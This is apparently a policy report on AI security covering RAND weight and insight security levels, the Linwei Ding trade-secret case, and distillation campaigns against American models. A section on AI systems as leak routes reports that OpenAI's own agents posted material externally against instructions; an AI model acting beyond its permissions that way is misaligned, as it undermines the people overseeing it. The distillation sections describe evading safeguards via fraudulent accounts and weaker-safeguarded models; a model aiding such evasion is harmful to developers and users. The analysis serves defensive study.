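| SL4 | Leading state agency on an ordinary operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million and the help of a state |
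| SL5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 leading experts, several years, up to $1 billion and the help of a state |

The attacker's budget is a thousand times larger at SL5 than at SL3. Nevo and colleagues estimated that the most capable states can each carry out more than 100 SL4 attacks a year. The definitions are also worded more cautiously at the higher levels. A developer at SL1 can "likely" stop the attacker, while one at SL5 could only plausibly claim to stop most attacks at that level.

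To decide what each level requires, Nevo and colleagues listed ways someone might steal weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Nevo and colleagues then proposed preliminary benchmark measures for each level. At SL2, for example, a developer keeps its weights only on servers, never on laptops.

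### Which level have developers reached?

In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart said that developers' current security levels are not public. She also said that some model weights were still on researchers' laptops, though she expected companies to move them into data centres. If this was still true when the 2024 benchmarks came out, those companies fell short of SL2 on that point. But the benchmarks are not a pass-or-fail test, and a company might reach the same level of security in a slightly different way.

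In May 2025 Anthropic said that it had strengthened its security, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. That sounds close to SL3, but SL3 also covers insiders, and Anthropic did not claim to protect its weights against all of them. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the RAND scale to recommend how well the company should guard models with particular dangerous abilities. These recommendations are targets, not evidence of the security the company has achieved.

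Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought it likely that many developers already take the measures in the two lowest levels of their scale for protecting insights, or should want to. They based this on expert opinion and did not inspect any company. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an early attempt to write requirements for SL5, the top security level, which Nevo and colleagues had only sketched. None of this gives good reason to think that a developer could stop a determined state.

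### Why insights need a different defence

Nevo and colleagues listed the settings in which a developer has to protect its weights, such as training, research and the servers that handle customer requests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made no such list for insights, because an insight usually exists in several forms at once. A company that guards its code well can still lose an insight through a slide made for executives or an employee who recently left.

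A RAND study published on 20 July 2026 lists 44 ways of obtaining insights from an AI developer. Of these, 38 came from the 2024 study. The six new ones include leaks by former employees, conversations designed to draw information out of staff, and people looking at screens. RAND asked twenty experts which attackers could use each way, ten of them in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. It also interviewed eight experts.

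The experts worried most about people. They thought even amateurs could exploit careless handling of passwords, badly configured systems and poor control over departing staff, because such attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. This is informed opinion, mostly from security specialists. Only one participant listed expertise in AI research, so the study probably describes the threats better than it describes how researchers would work under the proposed rules.

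The main proposed defence is to divide insights into compartments and give each person access only to the ones they need. Suppose that everyone who knows an insight has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know it, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If 50 people know it, the chance is about 5%. We made up these odds, and the calculation leaves out spies who choose whom to approach. A spy who knows which 50 people to befriend has a much better chance of getting the insight, but would still learn only what is in that compartment.

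Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapt the 2024 scale into five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which face the same five classes of attacker. Each level adds to the protections for weights:

- ISL1 adds very little, because ordinary measures such as two-step logins protect both weights and insights.
- ISL2 asks teams to share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. It also includes staff training and proper procedures for people who leave.
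- ISL3 makes the compartments formal. The company labels documents by sensitivity, bans personal devices for AI research and watches for unusual behaviour by staff.
- ISL4 separates compartments by encryption and cuts the most sensitive work off from outside networks. Staff face travel rules, have to report certain relationships and may need a second person present to open some material.
- ISL5 puts the work in isolated, shielded buildings. Nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments, nobody may work on the insights from home, and some staff might live on site.

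They don't tell developers which level to choose. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers mostly want the weights. But they recommend that any company that may need ISL3 or higher within several years start preparing its buildings, staff checks and suppliers early, since these take a long time. It would probably need the government's help to reach the top two levels.

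The experts generally agreed about the first two levels and the need for compartments. They disagreed about shielded rooms and other physical measures, which people from the intelligence services mostly considered essential and some cybersecurity specialists thought unnecessary or too expensive. They also disagreed about whether the higher levels were worth the lost productivity. Each side mostly accepted the other's facts, so more evidence about threats may not be enough to settle these disagreements.

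### AI systems as a way for secrets to get out

A company's own AI tools can leak information between projects it keeps separate. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may answer an engineer's question with a method from a project she isn't allowed to see, even if she means no harm. The same thing could happen if a company trains a model on its internal research and then lets many people use it. ISL2 therefore restricts the use of insights as training data, and ISL4 bans coding assistants that run on outside computers.

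An AI agent that can take actions, not just answer questions, could send the information outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its own agents had posted material externally, against instructions. Most security rules for insiders are designed for people who have something to lose, such as a job, and whom the company can interview afterwards. The rules may work less well for software that has wide access and that many employees run at once.

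### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) alleges that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The department raised the count to more than 1,000 files when it expanded the charges in February 2025. At the trial, prosecutors presented evidence that he had stolen more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026).

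The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, and a custom network card. They also covered the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. A thief can download much of the knowledge needed to build a data centre. The trade secrets in the case were not model weights, and they mostly fall outside RAND's definition of algorithmic insights, which excludes compute.

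Google had restricted these secrets to staff whose jobs involved them. It also logged certain file transfers and compared where employees logged in with their door-badge records. Some of this resembles what RAND recommends at ISL3, the level meant to stop insiders. Even so, the uploads continued for almost a year, during which Ding spent five months in China and helped a start-up there raise money.

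Google noticed only when Ding uploaded more files on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier uploads. On about 29 December, three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company, Zhisuan. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, which had begun about 19 months before. The FBI searched for evidence the following week.

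Google might never have looked so far back if Ding had not advertised his company. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft. A careful thief who stayed in the job and started no company would have been much harder to find. Many longer thefts may never be discovered, so we should not take the 19 months as typical.

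In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. He upheld the theft convictions and on 1 September sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that the sentencing guidelines had suggested six months at most.

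Both sides are appealing. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is contesting his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up programme that it said had financed Zhisuan) and three firms linked to MiraclePlus.

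What anyone gained from the files is much less clear. In November 2023 Ding sent the members of a Zhisuan chat group a document claiming that they had experience with Google's system and needed only to "replicate and upgrade" it before developing a version suited to China. Ding had worked on that system, so he could bring some tacit knowledge as well as the documents, but building a supercomputer also takes chips, money and many other engineers. His lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see much of the material, and that nobody had shown any commercial use of it. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that Zhisuan did develop a software platform to help train AI models, and that MiraclePlus denies investing in the company.

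## How can a rival learn from a model it can only query?

A rival can distil any model on sale by asking it questions and training its own model on the answers. This requires no inside access, whereas Linwei Ding needed a job at Google to get its files. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

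### How distillation works

A developer starts with a student model that works reasonably well. It writes thousands of prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as fixing software bugs, and sends them to the teacher, the model it can only query. It saves the answers and any reasoning the teacher shows, then filters them. It can run the code or check the arithmetic and throw out whatever fails, since a student trained on wrong answers learns to give them. Finally, it trains the student on what is left.

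A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and gives every possible next token a probability. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made of tokens y₁, y₂, … yₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability the student assigns to each token of the teacher's answer, given everything before it. The loss is zero if every token has probability 1 and grows as those probabilities fall.

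A company that distils its own model can see the probability the teacher gave each possible word, say 70% for one and 30% for another, and train the student to match those numbers. A customer usually sees only the word that came out, and so needs more answers to learn the same thing.

A rival can learn from a fairly small number of answers. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

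The teacher model can also grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude, Anthropic's model, do this using a marking scheme. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, so that the student model learns from its own attempts rather than only imitating the teacher.

### What a student learns and what it misses

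Distillation works well for mathematics and coding, where a developer can check the answers. DeepSeek's paper on R1 gives an unusually clear comparison, because DeepSeek controlled both the teacher and the student. It trained a Qwen model about a twentieth of R1's size on roughly 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The student then solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest, close to R1's 79.8%. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning and no teacher solved only 47%.

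Reasoning is a tempting target because it is expensive to develop and much cheaper to copy, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* points out. Hiding most of the reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, makes copying harder. But *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) found that student models could still improve substantially in mathematics, science and coding when the developer had hidden the teacher model's reasoning.

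There is less agreement about whether the student model improves on tasks unrelated to the prompts. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought these models nearly as good as ChatGPT, but the models had mostly picked up its style and improved little on tasks that the examples did not cover. Anthropic reports almost the opposite for reasoning. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it said that a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contained little about either. Both findings could be right, since a model uses general reasoning in nearly every task, while learning one fact seldom teaches it another. But Anthropic gave no figures, and the Berkeley models were far weaker than those that companies now train.

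Safeguards transfer poorly to a model trained on another model's answers. A developer that wants useful answers has no reason to collect refusals, and Anthropic says the protections built into Claude do not carry over to such a model.

The rival also doesn't learn how the developer trained the teacher. When the teacher improves, the rival has to collect new answers. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. East Germany's experience with stolen technology makes this worry reasonable.

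### Why a product cannot hide its answers

Arrow noted that using knowledge reveals part of it. When a developer sells the public access to a model, the part revealed is what customers pay for. The developer can hide the model's reasoning, but it must deliver the essay or computer program. An agent that works on the customer's computer reveals even more, because the customer can record each step it takes.

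A distiller can use the answers to questions that other people asked. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's exchanges with Claude. It also says that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models, apparently to keep the exchanges.

A rival can also buy the model's answers cheaply. In 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens of output from its mid-sized Sonnet models, so a billion tokens cost $15,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing the model that produced them.

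A rival can start collecting a model's outputs as soon as the model is on sale. Anthropic released a new model while it was watching what it believed was a MiniMax campaign, and says that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax still had to train a model on what it collected, but the manufacturers Mansfield studied took about a year just to learn the details of a rival's new product.

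### Who has accused whom

In a letter to Congress dated 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around OpenAI's defences, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

Eleven days later Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. In September Anthropic accused more companies and reported much larger numbers.

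| Company accused | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.AI, also called Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
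| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Anthropic gave an earlier count for Alibaba in a June letter to two senators. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic reported over 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two counts can't be added together.

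An exchange also doesn't necessarily become a training example. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and passed off the answers as coming from its Kimi model. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but it was also using Claude to serve its customers. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. On the other hand, Anthropic could count only the campaigns it noticed.

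All these figures come from Anthropic, which says it was wronged. It attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies, and outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, and argued in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them. The figures could still be accurate, and other companies have reported similar campaigns. Google, for example, described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

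### Testing the American agencies' claims

In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the broadest accusation yet. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

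Some details of the agencies' account conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list twelve American models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out after both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, two Gemini 2.5 previews in the spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 followed in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, all after the period the agencies gave.

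DeepSeek released new versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those, or work that never went into a released model. But most of the models on the list came out too late to have been used for the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, and DeepSeek may well have used them.

The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. But Anthropic, which owns Fable 5, reported in September that only one of its misuse cases involved Fable or its more powerful Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable it described was by Z.AI, which gave up. The agencies may have had information from elsewhere, but they do not say what.

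Their most important claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development and not just a supplement. As evidence, they cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This shows that the companies went to a lot of trouble to get answers from American models, but not how much worse their own models would have been without them.

The number of exchanges a rival collects is a poor measure of how much its model gains from them. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 151 billion tokens, or about 1% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. So the bulk of a large model's training data almost certainly comes from elsewhere. But developers use distilled answers mostly in the last stages of training, where a few thousand good examples can noticeably change what a model can do.

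Measuring how much the copying helped would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers and comparing the results, which only the Chinese companies could do. Just Security, a law and policy journal, says that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably varies with the skill being copied and the company copying it. No independent researcher appears to have published an estimate. The Stack, a technology news site, reported on a paper by eight researchers from seven institutions that suggests Kimi and GLM models may have drawn on American models' hidden reasoning. The paper independently supports the claim that copying happened, but it does not show how much it helped.

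People close to the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington thinks large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The White House made a more modest claim than the agencies in an April memo, which said, according to ASIS International, that distillers could release products that appear comparable "on select benchmarks".

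Distillation probably helps these companies a good deal, since they would be unlikely to run such large campaigns if it didn't. But the published evidence is not enough to justify the phrase "critical core".

### China's reply, and the argument over theft

The Chinese embassy called the White House memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), a Reuters report, says China has accused Washington of AI "hegemonism" and argued that American firms do the same thing. In July, Moonshot denied that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation, crediting its own innovations instead.

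American companies may well have distilled Chinese models, but doing so would not necessarily have broken the developers' terms. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that lets anyone distil it, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

Breaking those terms is a breach of contract, but it is less clear whether it is also theft. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally given customers the rights to the answers they receive. Copyright is a weak basis for a claim, because American courts require a human author. Trade secret law allows a manufacturer to take apart a rival's machine if it bought the machine honestly, and a distiller could argue that it is doing the same. However, Anthropic says that the resellers who supply Chinese companies open accounts with false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen access keys, and using a stolen card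 is illegal whatever the user does with the answers.

A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had lobbied their government instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. When the two governments discussed the issue in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned that some of the collection of model outputs could amount to theft. Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

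The charge that Beijing knows about the campaigns is also hard to assess. Reuters found documents in which the Chinese government encourages companies to use distillation, mainly to put cheaper AI into factories, but none in which it tells them to distil American models.

### Defences, and what they cost honest users

A developer can look for accounts that behave like distillers, which tend to send huge numbers of similar prompts about a few valuable skills. It can block these accounts or ask their owners to prove who they are. It can also hide more of the model's reasoning and share information about suspicious accounts with other companies. Anthropic does all of this. The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make what they collect less useful.

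Defences against distillation also make things harder for honest users. When users see only a summary of a model's reasoning, they have more trouble finding out why an answer is wrong. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups because fraudsters used these most often, so genuine students and researchers now face more checks too. An academic who sends a model 50,000 test questions may look much like someone trying to distil it.

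Even an accurate detector will flag many innocent people if distillers are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million accounts belong to distillers, and that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would catch 900 distillers and flag 9,990 honest accounts, or about eleven for each distiller caught. The real rates aren't public. Honest users can complain if the developer blocks them, but they may never find out if it quietly gives them worse answers, and some of them will be relying on those answers for their work. Anthropic says it wants to avoid making its products worse for legitimate customers, but it has not published a measure of how much they are affected.

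### Have the defences slowed anyone?

Distillers often respond to a defence by switching to other accounts or models. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Z.AI tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. It turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because its staff thought these had weaker safeguards. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to those companies' models after OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. One company's defences therefore achieve less if another company sells a model that is nearly as good and easier to distil. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos 5 model, but it had never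 offered that model to the general public.

Switching teachers still takes time, and there is some evidence of delay. Reuters reported on 26 November 2026 that Z.AI had fallen behind on GLM-5.5, its next flagship model (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Two unnamed people said the company had planned to release it that month. One of them said better safeguards against distillation were partly to blame, and that Z.AI had hoped to finish by the end of the year. A person familiar with Moonshot said safeguards had slowed its work too. If so, Moonshot was still distilling American models some months after it denied having built K3 that way.

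New American limits on rented computing power could delay GLM-5.5 into 2027. But the model was already late when they took effect on 19 November, so they can hardly explain the earlier delay. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), published a day after the Reuters report, still gave the end of the year as Z.AI's target.

The delay from November to the end of the year is about a month, and the safeguards may account for only part of it. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as Z.AI's existing model, and a project of that size can run late for many reasons. Insiders might also prefer to blame American safeguards rather than their own engineering. On 23 November Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, built on the existing one. The company said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If that is true, Z.AI can still make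 progress through its own research while its flagship is late.

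## How far behind are AI followers, and do leaks keep them close?

In most comparisons published in 2026, the best Chinese and open-weight models perform about as well as the best American models did four to eight months earlier. These two groups overlap because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models.

The research group Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested one Chinese model on nine benchmarks in five fields. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of hacking skills only. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two results from the autumn.

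| Measure | Follower | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | Chinese models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
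| UK AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photos | Open-weight models | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates all measure how far behind followers are, not how long they would take to catch up, and they show different trends. UK AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the gap has narrowed by its measure, while Epoch's average lag grew by a month.

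Epoch's lag estimates of three and four months are low partly because its test is lenient. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch's method may count the two models as equal. If Epoch required the follower's score to be strictly higher, the average lag in 2026 would be six months.

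How far behind the followers are also depends on the task, as the blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. The ranking came from Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published preliminary results on hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a second test of 41 tasks, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so in about 20.

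### Why test scores can hide part of a lead

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing any results, and some of them are not public. V4 Pro came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one public mathematics contest, solving 97% of the problems to GPT-5.5's 100%. But on a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%.

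Developers can tune a model for public tests, and the test questions may end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also noted that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers sometimes rent an open-weight model from an outside provider, and some providers run the models badly. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro on cloud chips itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

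Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), this figure comes from Arena, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and a ByteDance model had 1,464. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so only the difference between them is meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing the models. By the usual formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure is therefore almost useless for estimating how long China would need to catch up. The Index also compares it with a 2023 gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points, which is in different units.

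Percentages also mislead when a test has a maximum score. Suppose a leader gets 90% of the answers right and a follower 80%, and some years later they get 99% and 98%. The gap has shrunk from ten points to one, but the follower still makes twice as many mistakes. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that on any measure that rises with compute and has an upper limit, the gap between two developers eventually closes, even if one increases its compute exponentially faster. If we count how many times each developer has halved its error rate, the one whose compute grows faster keeps extending its lead. Whether followers are catching up can therefore depend on whether users need an adequate answer or the most reliable one.

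Nearly all these figures also leave out models that developers keep to themselves. If we measure from release dates,

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it. If a follower releases its models one month after finishing them and seems to be four months behind by release date, a leader with OpenAI's delay is really ten months ahead. The usual correction for these delays is probably smaller now that companies release their models sooner. But Epoch AI warns that leading companies do not always release their most capable models. Public tests become a less reliable measure of a company's lead as it holds back more of its best work.

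### How much of a model's performance comes from compute?

If leading companies owe their position to secret methods, leaks could cost them most of it. If they owe it to compute, leaks matter less. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They asked how far compute, release date and developer could explain each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Their equation is

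ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the share of questions the model gets right, corrected for guessing, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. C is the training compute, calculated as six operations per parameter for each token of training text. The period effect δ is the same for all models released at about the same time and captures progress shared by the whole field. The developer effect ν captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than expected for their compute. The remainder ε is specific to the individual model.

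They estimated β at 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.79, or 2.2. That would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. Dividing any other effect by β gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have the same effect. The period effect for the last nine months of the data was 0.69 compared with the first year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as a typical developer in late 2024 to get the same score.

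For the best models, compute mattered far more than either kind of progress. The top model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the top model in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute, which was enough by itself to account for the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of leading models to compute.

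The most efficient developers still got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did. This gap is weaker evidence of valuable secrets than it looks, because the highest figures belong to Nvidia and Microsoft, which were not making the best models. The estimate for OpenAI was about a tenfold advantage, but it is so uncertain that OpenAI might have had no advantage. Efficiency also differed by a factor of 41 between a company's more and less efficient models, though the company presumably had the same secrets available for all of them.

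Some of the 61-fold difference probably comes from distillation. Mertens and colleagues say the developer effect includes the use of teacher models. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models, and Nvidia made its 4-billion-parameter Minitron by cutting down a larger model and using the original as the teacher. The compute that Mertens and colleagues count for Minitron would cover only about 100 billion tokens of training, far less than a developer would normally use for a new model of that quality. Their count seems to leave out the compute Nvidia used to train the teacher, and so to make Minitron look more efficient than it was.

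The study has other weaknesses. Companies do not publish how much compute they used for their largest closed models, so the study uses an outside website's estimates. But compute remained the main factor when Mertens and colleagues left those models out. They also excluded reasoning models, because they had no data on how much compute these use to answer questions. Reasoning models matter most now, and the best of them have little left to gain on MMLU-Pro. The shared 7.5-fold gain may not describe steady progress, since the estimate was already as high for the middle period as for the last one.

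More importantly for the question of leaks, the period effect includes everything the field learned in common, whether from published papers, gossip or independent discovery, and we can't use the equation to separate these sources.

### How far behind should a follower be?

Followers usually have much less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.AI) combined.

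Suppose that a follower knows every method the leader knows but has a tenth of its compute, and that effective compute grows 15-fold a year for both, the rate implied by the figures in RAND's study of algorithmic insights. The follower reaches any given level later by

log(10) / log(15) = 0.85 years

or about ten months. Leaks could not reduce this lag any further, because the follower already knows everything.

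The measured lag between Chinese and American models is a little shorter, at seven or eight months. At 15-fold growth, that corresponds to having a fifth or a sixth of the leader's effective compute, so the followers would be getting between one and a half and two times as much out of their compute as the leader does. This estimate is very rough. The advantage would disappear if public tests overstate the followers' progress by a few months, or if their real shortage of compute is fivefold instead of tenfold. But the estimate suggests that the followers have a fairly modest advantage in efficiency, and that using the leader's methods would not be enough to produce it.

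Distillation could help keep followers close. Epoch guesses that it can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The evidence is thin. In one case, a model called Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but its training combined distillation with other improvements.

Epoch is more doubtful that copied methods help followers much, because leaders can copy too, especially from companies that publish their models. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if they could learn what works from their rivals.

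### How followers can stay close without leaks

Two companies may find the same thing independently. For example, six laboratories might be looking for the same method without any contact. Each would need 24 months on average and has the same chance of succeeding in any month. With six teams trying at once, the first success comes after four months on average (24/6), and the second comes an average of 4.8 months later (24/5). That gap is about as long as the lags in the table, so lags of this length can occur without leaks.

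But luck alone would sometimes put a follower in front, and every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 was American, according to Epoch AI. (The Next Web reports that Chinese models have held first place on Arena several times since February 2025.) If independent discovery explains much of the short lag, the leaders must also make discoveries consistently faster, probably because they can test more ideas at once. Followers working on the same problems from the same scientific literature would then find most of the same answers some months later.

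Open publication also keeps followers close. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) observes that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and code, and argues that this helps them stay near the frontier with limited compute. When DeepSeek publishes a method that works, Moonshot and Z.AI can adopt it without spying. Leading American companies have become more secretive since 2023, but open-weight models' lag on Epoch's index grew by only about a month. Followers may have learned through other routes what those companies no longer publish, or they may never have needed it much.

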